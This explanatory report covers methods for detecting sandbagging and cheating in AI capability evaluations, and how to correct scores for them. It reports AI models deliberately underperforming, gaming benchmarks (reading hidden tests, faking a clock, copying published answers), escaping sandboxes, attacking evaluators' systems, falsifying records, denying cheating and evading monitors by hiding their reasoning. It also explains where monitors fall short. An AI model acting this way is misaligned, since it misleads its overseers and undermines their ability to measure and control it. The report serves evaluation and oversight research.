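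A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team told a model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, then gave it true or false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the two conditions from the model's activity. The team then ran the probe on evaluation transcripts, hoping that the model's activity during sandbagging would resemble its activity during dishonesty.

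The probe's scores on Cedar were clearly raised across many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell when the model received its password. The blue team would have done somewhat better in the first phase if it had trusted its probes more. But the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also raised the probes' scores, as the red team had hoped. The blue team rightly discarded Oak's final-layer probe after finding that its scores didn't rise when Oak was told to sandbag.

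It is also hard to decide how high a probe's score must be to count as evidence of sandbagging. In UK AISI's earlier work on hacking tasks, Bloom and Cooney report that probes scored a randomly chosen transcript of instructed sandbagging above a randomly chosen honest one at least 97% of the time, compared with 74% for a monitor that read the text. But an evaluator testing an unknown model has no labelled examples with which to set the cut-off. When the researchers set it using ordinary chat conversations, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging transcripts (88%) and wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts.

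Probes may also detect the wrong thing. Soopal and colleagues trained one to tell their sandbagging model from the original, and it separated the two perfectly. But it also flagged at least 99% of examples from two models they had fine-tuned harmlessly, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Training the probe against a matched harmless model fixed this within one training run, but the improved probe met their standard on only one of five new runs.

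Noise injection tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by adding small random changes to a model's weights. These changes should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt the underperformance before they damage the skill, which would raise the score. Researchers measure this effect by dividing the model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that were simply told to sandbag.

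The effect was far smaller on Cedar and Oak, which the researchers tested only after the game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, which would raise a normal score of 40% to about 44% and 42% respectively. The two sets of results also overlapped considerably. Some of the rise was probably luck, because taking the best of several scores that vary by chance tends to give a ratio above 1 even if the noise doesn't help.

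### Why one correct answer worked best

In the second phase, the blue team took a single transcript of Claude solving a task from the evaluation, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been deliberately underperforming, and the team correctly identified it. The team missed Oak only because it ran out of time to use this method on the hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

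The method worked because the red team had hidden the models' abilities without removing them. One example was enough to make a model use what it already knew instead of imitating its weaker counterpart. Training on a different subject from the one being tested was unreliable, though. Training Cedar on science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, so the blue team wrongly cleared it.

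Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. These models may not have been performing at their best at first, so a good example helped them for the same reasons that better prompts help any model. Keeping the highest-scoring version would also have favoured lucky results. Tic-tac-toe scores rose to almost 100% in most cases because the computer opponent always played the same way and the example showed a winning sequence of moves, so the training in effect leaked the answer.

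A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and the size of the increase doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. The paper recommends that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they score a dangerous-capability test, without first having to prove it is present. This is sensible for a rule-out test, since the main downside is that some models will look slightly more capable than they were.

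The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but neither sandbagger's performance improved. On most tasks, scores fell.

Fine-tuning can fail to correct underperformance if the training examples lack whatever triggers it. Soopal and colleagues trained their sandbagging model on 50 correct maths answers, using prompts that didn't mention an audit. Its accuracy on prompts that did mention one fell from 4% to 1%. The model already answered properly without that mention, so there was nothing for the training to correct. Cedar and Oak were easier to correct because they sandbagged by default.

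A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be even harder to catch. It could perform well during training and hold back again afterwards. If the evaluators used reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that they never had a success to reward. But it might instead be easier to catch, because it would have to work out when to underperform and might reveal this in its reasoning. With ten models and one blue team, the game can't provide detection rates for any of these cases.

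A more immediate obstacle is that outside testers can't always train the models they evaluate, as UK AISI notes in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, its summary of the study. UK AISI adds that open-ended tasks may have no perfect answer to train on. It still considers detection worth pursuing because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

### What a clean result is worth

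Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and they have a test that catches half of all sandbaggers and never flags an honest model. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be sandbagging and the test would catch 25. The other 975 would pass, including 25 sandbaggers. Passing the test therefore lowers the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to 25/975, or about 2.6%.

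| Sandbaggers caught | Honest models flagged | Probability of sandbagging after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 4.5% |

False alarms make a clean result less informative and a flag much weaker evidence of sandbagging. In the third row, the test would flag 25 sandbaggers and 190 honest models, so a flagged model would have only a 12% chance of sandbagging. The first phase of the auditing game went worse than any row in the table. The blue team suspected all three honest models and cleared only one model, which was sandbagging.

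These rates apply to whole models. A monitor that catches only 11% of sandbagged answers could still expose a model that sandbagged on 60 questions. If each answer were an independent chance to catch the model, the chance of missing all 60 would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the misses probably aren't independent, because a model that can keep its plans out of its reasoning on one question can probably do so on the next.

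The same problem limits how much a second test adds. If the second test also caught half of sandbaggers, independently of the first, two clean results would lower the probability of sandbagging to 1.3%. Reading transcripts and trying new prompts wouldn't lower it that far for a model like Cedar, which got past both. A probe or fine-tuning would add more, because neither depends on the model revealing in its writing that it is sandbagging.

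Evaluators cannot make up for a weak sandbagging test by running the capability test more often, because a model that consistently underperforms on purpose would fail every attempt.

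## Auditing transcripts for cheating

Cheating is easier to find in a transcript than sandbagging, because cheating requires an action, such as searching for a solution or editing a test. But there is a lot to read. The Cybench transcripts that Kouremetis and colleagues audited contain about 168,000 messages. Reviewers who read only a small sample will often miss rare behaviour. If models cheat in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of seeing a case.

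CAISI built a tool in which AI monitors read the transcripts and people check what the monitors report. Hamin and Edelman used it to find CAISI's cases of models looking up flags and overloading servers.

### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI writes a separate rubric for each benchmark. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, gives examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and includes an "other" category for anything new (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

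Each monitor receives the rubric, the transcript, the run's score and the intended solution. On SWE-bench Verified the solution is the official fix, and on Cybench it is a write-up or a working exploit. CAISI added the score and the solution after early versions went wrong, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Without the score, the monitors struggled to tell whether the agent had succeeded. Without the solution, they raised false alarms, particularly on capture-the-flag challenges, where designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate route can look like a shortcut.

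Three different models review each transcript. For every suspected violation, a model gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the message numbers a person needs to check it. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5.

Averaging reduces the effect of one monitor's mistakes, but it can also override a monitor that is right. If one monitor gives a 9 and the others give 3 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the case is dropped. CAISI looks for such disagreements while developing a rubric, because they often mean a rule is unclear, and then rewrites the rule.

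The first version of a rubric is deliberately too broad. It may flag every internet search, or every success that differs from the intended solution. Reviewers read the flagged transcripts, throw out the false alarms and tighten the rubric, and the monitors then check the transcripts again. CAISI keeps the human labels so that it can test later versions against them. Starting broad makes sense because reviewers can correct a false alarm but will probably never see a case that no monitor flagged.

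Transcript review also reveals differences in set-up between evaluators. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

A monitor can still overlook one short command in a long transcript. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed more cheating when a transcript ran past 100 messages. In one example, around step 200, the agent searched its whole file system for the flag. The researchers added a simple program that looks for suspicious text, such as a competition's name in a web search or a command that opens a flag file.

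The program can't use context to tell cheating from legitimate actions, though. Opening the flag file on the agent's own machine is cheating, but sending the same command to the target server as part of an attack is a legitimate way to do the task. When the program found something the monitor hadn't flagged, the monitor re-examined that action, and a person resolved any remaining disagreement.

### Whether a shortcut earned credit

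A suspicious action doesn't by itself make a score wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, an audit method that separately checks whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit.

HackDetect works on finished runs. It first picks out events that might matter, such as the opening of a private file. A monitor, GPT-5.5 in most of the study, then examines each event along with the task's rules and the scorer's output. The monitor has to cite the exact messages and files behind its answer, and a finding fails if it cites something that isn't in the record.

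One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent submitted that design, and the scorer gave it full marks. The transcript showed no attempt by the agent to find a design of its own. The answer to all three questions is yes, so the score is a misleading measure of whether the agent can discover such a design.

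If an agent reads a hidden file it shouldn't have, but nothing from the file reaches the submission, its score is unaffected. The same is true if it copies leaked answers and scores zero. A score can also be wrong when the agent has exploited nothing. For example, on WildClawBench, a test of long real-world tasks, the scorer gave full credit to an empty submission.

Some shortcuts look like good engineering. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured only how long it took to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds. Programmers routinely store results this way, so to see the problem, a monitor has to know how the scorer works as well as what the intended solution is.

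### Measuring the inflation

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it,

with both scores coming from the same task. The second score usually requires another run with the shortcut closed, or a comparable run that didn't use it. HackDetect leaves *G* blank if no such score exists.

In one example, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The test listed the variables in causal order, so a program could score well by assuming that earlier variables cause later ones. That assumption raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, which gives a *G* of 0.621.

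*G* also accounts for tasks that a model could have solved without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 Cybench tasks with no rule against cheating and 20 when told to work legitimately, so its *G* is (19 − 20)/23, or about −4 percentage points. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so this one-task difference is not evidence of inflation or deflation.

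*G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 in the five cases where Shao and colleagues had a comparison. These values aren't typical. The 1.00 comes from the empty submission, the researchers constructed the causal-order case, and two others come from the developers of another benchmark, who found the flaws while building it. The smallest value is the difference between the average for runs that closely matched a published source (0.850) and the average for runs that didn't (0.403), and those groups may have differed in other ways too.

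A large *G* on one task may also have little effect on the overall score. If 10% of runs used a shortcut that raised their scores by 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.05.

### What HackDetect found on 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The table shows how many had a supported finding that a shortcut affected the score.

| Benchmark | Transcripts | With a finding | Share |
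|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 | 10.8% |
| All others | 1,619 | 39 | 2.4% |

Frontier Science, a set of research questions, accounts for 77% of the findings. In most of these findings, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The 494 transcripts cover only the runs that passed, out of 960 in total. Shortcuts therefore affected about two-thirds of the passes, or about a third of all runs.

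The overall rate, 431 of 2,385 or 18%, isn't meaningful because the sample isn't random. For five of the benchmarks, including both SWE-bench sets in the table, the researchers audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious. Most of the other transcripts came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor's settings and the amount of human review also varied between batches, and GPT-5.5 judged its own work in 283 of the Frontier Science transcripts.

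The benchmarks mostly cover general skills such as coding and web research, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models cheat on tests of hacking or biology. There is stronger evidence that the type of shortcut depends on the test. Models copied published answers on Frontier Science, while on AutoLab they also exploited hidden files, predictable task generators and weak scoring.

### UK AISI's study of attempted cheating

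In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models tried to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks. The study counted as cheating any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that the model took as a shortcut to its goal. None of the prompts encouraged cheating. Each model had 475 runs, according to Constantin, and the rates below are from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

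| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

That makes 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but models next to each other in the table could easily swap places if UK AISI repeated the test. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI thinks that the details of each model's training, including its alignment training, matter more than its capability.

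The most common cheating methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried to gain extra privileges on the machine they ran on. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while the Claude models tended to get around the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment an agent runs in. Models often tried several methods, sometimes within one run.

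The most serious case came from a task that UK AISI had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. One model kept trying to cheat. It wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and obtained no information, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The Hugging Face incident also involved a persistent agent working on an impossible task.

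### Attempts and successes

The rates in UK AISI's table are for attempted cheating, so GPT-5.4's 14.1% doesn't mean its score was 14 points too high. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge those results have never included a cheated success. It can't rule out a cheated success that neither its staff nor its monitor noticed.

In a study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the strictest warning cut the number of runs with cheating by about three-quarters and the number of passes obtained through cheating even more, from 78 to 11.

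The choice of denominator can make similar results look very different. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another Cybench audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464). That rate should be compared with their own 37.1%, which is also a share of successful runs, and not with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all runs.

On a well-protected test, cheating may barely affect the scores. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,912 runs by 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks. A separate offline machine scored the finished work, and before release the designers had told agents to try to score highly without doing the tasks. The researchers gave a run zero for deliberate cheating only if the cheating affected the graded work. This rule changed eight scores, or 0.3% of the total, because the other runs it applied to had already scored zero. Keeping the eight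 original scores would not have changed any model's rank.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable substitute for auditing its transcript, though it would take much less work. UK AISI tried this and found that models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A denial therefore doesn't show that a model didn't cheat, and an evaluator who relied on admissions would mostly find cases that the model recognised as cheating.

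Written reasoning was also a poor guide to cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none for the cheating action. Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. UK AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

Even when a model considered the rules, it sometimes broke them. In one run, Sol questioned whether it was allowed to use a particular interface to the system, then took a different forbidden action. A monitor that looked only for signs of hesitation might have recorded this as good behaviour.

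UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that the problem is growing, with models now able to solve harder problems without visible reasoning. Monitors that see only actions have trouble too. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

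Monitors also depend on accurate transcripts, which is a problem if agents can falsify their own records, as some did during the Hugging Face incident.

### How many cheats monitors catch

To measure a monitor's accuracy, evaluators need transcripts whose correct labels they already know. METR built a dataset for this called MALT, which has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed that 1,014 were harmless. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless but estimates that about 6% of them are mislabeled, so it tested its monitors only on the reviewed ones.

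Each monitor read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as a reminder of the task, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR chose a cut-off that flagged 5% of harmless runs, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging, and GPT-5 performed best overall.

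Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to detecting cheating but made sandbagging harder to detect. METR had few cheating runs with visible reasoning, so the cheating result is tentative. It is plausible, though, because a cheat usually has to appear in the agent's code or commands, while a model can fail on purpose without doing anything unusual.

Monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but it changed the clock so that the program would appear to take a thousandth of the time. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and described the changes as valid improvements.

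The 87% figure is probably too high for cheating that nobody has seen before. METR found many of MALT's 103 examples of unprompted cheating through odd scores, keyword searches and earlier AI monitors, so the set may leave out the kinds of cheating that all of those methods miss. METR tried to get more examples by instructing models to cheat, but this didn't work very well. With only 103 examples, chance alone could also move the figure by 6 or 7 points either way.

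The sandbagging examples have a different weakness. METR found no severe unprompted cases, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, then had another model remove any mention of the instructions from the reasoning. This produced 1,505 transcripts, and the sandbagging is obvious in many of them. METR doesn't think a good result on MALT is enough to show that a monitor would work on real threats.

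### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

Evaluators who know roughly how often a monitor errs can estimate how much cheating there was. Suppose models cheat in 80 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 85% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Honest | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags 11.4% of the runs, more than the 8% that actually involve cheating, even though it misses 12 cheats. False alarms outnumber misses because there are many more honest runs than cheating ones.

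Let *p* be the true cheating rate, *d* the share of cheats that the monitor detects and *a* the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate *f* is then

*f* = *dp* + *a*(1 − *p*).

Solving this for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*).

Here that is (0.114 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.064/0.80 = 8%.

Evaluators can get the same answer by reading all 114 flagged transcripts. If they judge each one correctly, they confirm 68 cheats, and dividing 68 by the detection rate of 0.85 gives 80. This takes longer, but it doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate, and it identifies which runs to correct, while the formula only estimates how many there are. Evaluators still have to decide how to score those runs.

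When cheating is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false. If models cheat in 1% of 10,000 runs, a monitor that catches 85% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag 85 cheating runs and 495 honest runs. About 85% of its 580 flags are therefore false. With these error rates, most flags are false whenever fewer than about 5.6% of runs involve cheating.

A small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate can then ruin the estimate. In the first example, assuming 3% instead of 5% raises the estimated cheating rate from 8% to about 10%, while assuming 7% lowers it to under 6%. In the second, where the monitor flags 5.8% of runs, assuming a false-alarm rate of 6% gives an estimated cheating rate slightly below zero.

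The error rates also affect comparisons between models. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating, but they are lower bounds only if the monitor raised few false alarms. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. If the monitor had made errors at the rates in the example, GPT-5.4's 14.1% would fall to about 11.4% and Mythos Preview's 7.8% to 3.5%. GPT-5.4 would then have cheated more than three times as often as Mythos Preview, instead of less than twice as often.

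HackDetect's results on Frontier Science need to be corrected upward. Shao and colleagues checked the method against 53 transcripts that people had labelled. It caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the source paper, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. The test excluded the other three, in which the model had answered from memory. HackDetect flagged 67% of passes on Frontier Science, which would imply a true cheating rate of about 84%, given a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. This estimate is very rough, because with only 12 honest transcripts the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

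In the same check, 94% of the flags were correct, mainly because most of the transcripts contained copying. If only 5% of them had contained copying, about 19% of the flags would have been correct at the same error rates. Evaluators therefore can't assume the 94% figure holds for other benchmarks.

Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce the false alarms. If their errors were independent, two monitors like the one in the example would both flag 72% of cheats and only 0.25% of honest runs. In the 10,000 runs with 1% cheating, about three-quarters of the flags would then be correct. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both monitors may well misjudge the same transcript. Combining a monitor with a keyword search, as Kouremetis and colleagues did, should help more with missed cases, since the two methods fail for different reasons.

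The detection rate is harder to check than the false-alarm rate, because the missed cheats are in transcripts that nobody has read. Evaluators can read a random sample of those transcripts, but they need a large one. In the first example, the 886 unflagged runs contain 12 cheats, so a reviewer who read 100 of those runs would find no cheats about a quarter of the time.

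## Calculating error bars when some runs are invalid

Evaluators can use an audit to identify roughly which runs involved cheating or refusal, but they still have to decide how to count those runs. That decision can affect the result more than chance does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's ability varied more than 20-fold depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

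### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR reports ability as a 50% time horizon, measured by how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. The suite it used for Sol has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each model attempts every task six times.

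METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve links the probability of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the odds are even when *t* equals *h*. The other parameter, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the odds are *h*/*t*, so a model with a 4-hour horizon would solve 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

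This formula makes long horizons unstable. With *β* again at 1, a model that solves 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. The horizon rises to 64 hours if the model solves 80%, and to about 300 hours if it solves 95%. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so one extra solved task raises the success rate at that length by 20 points. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

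### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
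|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheated runs as failures. This keeps a model from gaining by cheating, but it assumes that Sol couldn't have done any of those tasks honestly. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for most of the Cybench tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed by cheating.

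Nor is 11.3 hours a safe minimum. If METR missed some cheating, those runs are still in the data as successes.

Counting the cheated runs as successes gives Sol credit for reading answers. It also raises the estimated horizon to 270 hours, far outside the range of the test, since none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

Discarding the runs assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on the comparable runs that remain. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the curve relied more on shorter ones. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

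Some evidence suggests that results on short tasks are a poor guide to results on long ones. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave open models chains of steps that a program could check. In one experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the chain ended there, but 573 of 800 did when the chain continued to 48. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain much of the difference. The tasks were synthetic and the two models were fairly small, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about Sol.

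METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The treatment of cheating changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the 95% interval under the usual method spans a factor of 8. That interval doesn't account for doubt about how to treat cheating, so a reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

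### GPT-5.4 and newer models

METR added GPT-5.4 to its results in April 2026. An AI-generated news report under the name of Smith gives GPT-5.4's horizon as about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure. The report wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work on its own, so it isn't an ideal source, but the figure is plausible. Sol's estimate under the same rule is twice as long, but 5.7 hours falls inside Sol's interval, so the difference doesn't firmly establish that Sol is better.

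Models that don't cheat a lot can also have wide intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally because the model had solved so much of the test. The original series of estimates ended in May 2026, when METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

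METR published a new set of tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make high time horizons less dependent on a handful of results. But people rarely have time to complete such tasks several times, so human completion times for them will probably depend more on estimates.

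### When a shortcut is evidence of danger

Some shortcuts invalidate a score but still reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose a model taking a hacking test breaks out of its sandbox and copies the flag from the evaluators' own server. It hasn't shown that it can solve the task, but it has broken into a real system that people were trying to protect. Recording the run only as a failure would leave out the most important result of the test.

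The Hugging Face attack is a real example. It was useless for measuring how many ExploitGym tasks OpenAI's agents could solve, but it showed that a large group of agents could break into a company's live systems.

If a model uses an exploit during a run, evaluators can mark the run invalid for the assigned task and record the exploit separately, noting how difficult it was.

| What the model did | What else it shows | What an expert should check |
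|---|---|---|
| Downloaded a published solution | Ability to search the web | Whether it adapted the solution |
| Flooded a server until it stopped responding | Very little | Whether the server had normal protection |
| Used a submission to read hidden tests | Ability to find and exploit a flaw in the scorer | Whether the task's files gave the flaw away |
| Broke out of the sandbox | Ability to attack a real system | Whether the flaw was already known, and how long a skilled person would need |

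Evaluators shouldn't turn the separate record of break-ins into a success rate. Each test environment has different flaws, and nobody asked the model to look for them, so there is no sensible number of attempts to divide by. A single confirmed break-in can show that a model has an ability, but the model may have it even if a hundred runs contain no break-in.

To measure how reliably the model can break into the system, evaluators can build an isolated copy and have the model try repeatedly. Each attempt should start fresh, without notes from the original run. Evaluators should also record the model's willingness to break the rules separately, since a model that breaks in only when instructed poses a different risk from one that breaks in to finish an unrelated task.

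### Setting bounds on honest ability

The assumptions behind different ways of handling cheating are easier to see on a test with a simple pass rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, with 40 clean successes, 20 successes by cheating, 30 full failures and 10 refusals. The evaluators want to know how often it would succeed if it made an honest, full effort every time.

Let *a* be the share of the 20 cheated attempts that the model would have passed honestly, and *b* the share of the 10 refused attempts that it would have passed if it had tried. The honest success rate is then

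40% + (20% × *a*) + (10% × *b*).

Each way of counting the runs amounts to choosing values for *a* and *b*.

| Treatment | *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheats and refusals as failures | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Discard cheats, count refusals as failures | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Discard both | 0.57 | 0.57 | 57% |
| Count cheats as successes, refusals as failures | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Count both as successes | 1 | 1 | 70% |

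The evaluators can't tell from the 100 results which row is right. If the model cheats when it is stuck, *a* will be low, but if it cheats because a shortcut is quicker, *a* may be close to 1. They can say without guessing that the honest rate for these attempts lies between 40% and 70%, provided that they have classified every run correctly and that the 30 failures were real.

These bounds don't allow for chance. If the attempts are independent, the usual 95% margin for a success rate *p* over *n* attempts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 attempts, the margin is 9.6 points for the lower bound of 40% and 9.0 points for the upper bound of 70%. Subtracting the margin from the lower bound and adding it to the upper one gives a range of about 30% to 79%.

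More attempts of the same kind would narrow this range only slightly. With 1,000 attempts and the same proportions, it would run from 37% to 73%, because the 30-point gap due to cheating and refusals would remain.

In this example, closing the loopholes and rerunning the 30 doubtful attempts with a helpful-only model would reduce the uncertainty more than adding 900 attempts. Suppose the model then passes 12 of the 20 tasks on which it had cheated and 6 of the 10 it had refused. The corrected pass rate is 58%, with a range of about 48% to 68%. The reruns may slightly overstate the model's ability, because a model that cheated after failing to solve a task legitimately gets a second try.

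The lower bound also depends on the monitor. If it caught 85% of the cheats, the 20 it found imply a total of about 23.5 (20/0.85). The other 3.5 are among the 40 apparently clean successes. Removing them lowers the bound from 40% to about 36%, and allowing for sampling error lowers it further, to 27%.

The upper bound stays at 70%, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating too. The 85% detection rate may be wrong if the cheats the monitor misses differ from the ones it catches, so evaluators should try several values. If the rate were 50%, there would be 20 hidden cheats, and the lower bound would fall to 20%.

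### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

The calculation so far treats the 100 attempts as independent. That would be reasonable if the model tried 100 unrelated tasks once each, but many evaluations use fewer tasks and give the model several attempts at each. If a model fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, so a second attempt adds less information than an attempt at a new task.

Suppose the 100 attempts were ten tries at each of ten tasks. If the correlation between two tries at the same task is *ρ* and there are *m* tries per task, the variance of the average rises by a factor of

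1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten tries per task and a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 5.5, and the margin of error grows by the square root of that, about 2.3. The 100 attempts carry only as much information as about 18 independent ones. The bounds of 40% and 70% widen to about 17% and 91%, ignoring cheats that the monitor missed. This range is still too narrow because the usual formula works poorly with so few tasks. A standard correction for having only ten tasks widens it to about 14% to 94%.

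Even 1,000 tries at each of the same ten tasks would shrink the margin around 40% only from 22.5 points to 21.5. The margin stays large because ten tasks are a small sample of the tasks the evaluators might have chosen. If they wanted to know only about those ten, for example because each represented a specific attack, extra tries would be well worth making.

A correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task isn't unusually high. METR reports that when GPT-5 attempted tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If it succeeded about half the time on the rest, the correlation would be at least two-thirds.

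The pattern holds across METR's results. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the attempts were independent.

Attempts might also resemble each other because evaluators ran them together, for instance while a server was failing. Zhao compared METR's runs from the same batch with runs of the same task from different batches and found no clear extra similarity. But the check was weak, since in simulations it detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

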